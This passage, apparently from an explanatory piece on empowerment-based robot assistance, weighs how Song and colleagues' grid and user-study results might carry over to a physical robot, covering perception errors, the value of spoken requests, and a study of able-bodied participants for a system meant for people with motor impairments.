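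In the grid experiments, the software gave the empowerment-based assistants the exact position of every object, so they never had to locate objects themselves. AvE would also need a simulation of the real table, and errors in that simulation would change its reward. An assistant that failed to detect a cup might block the person's way to it without lowering its empowerment score.

People in Song and colleagues' study could also tell the robot what they wanted. In the block-moving grid, one spoken sentence would often have ended the deadlock that made goal inference fail. Comparisons in which the user can't speak therefore probably overstate how useful empowerment would be compared with an assistant that understands requests, although people don't always know or say exactly what they want.

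For these reasons, moving to a physical robot would more likely expose weaknesses than reveal strengths. But Song and colleagues' study also differs from everyday use, because they intend the system for people with motor impairments and all 17 participants were able-bodied. Someone who finds a joystick tiring or painful might value the reduced effort much more than these participants did, or might find it harder to take over when the robot needs help.
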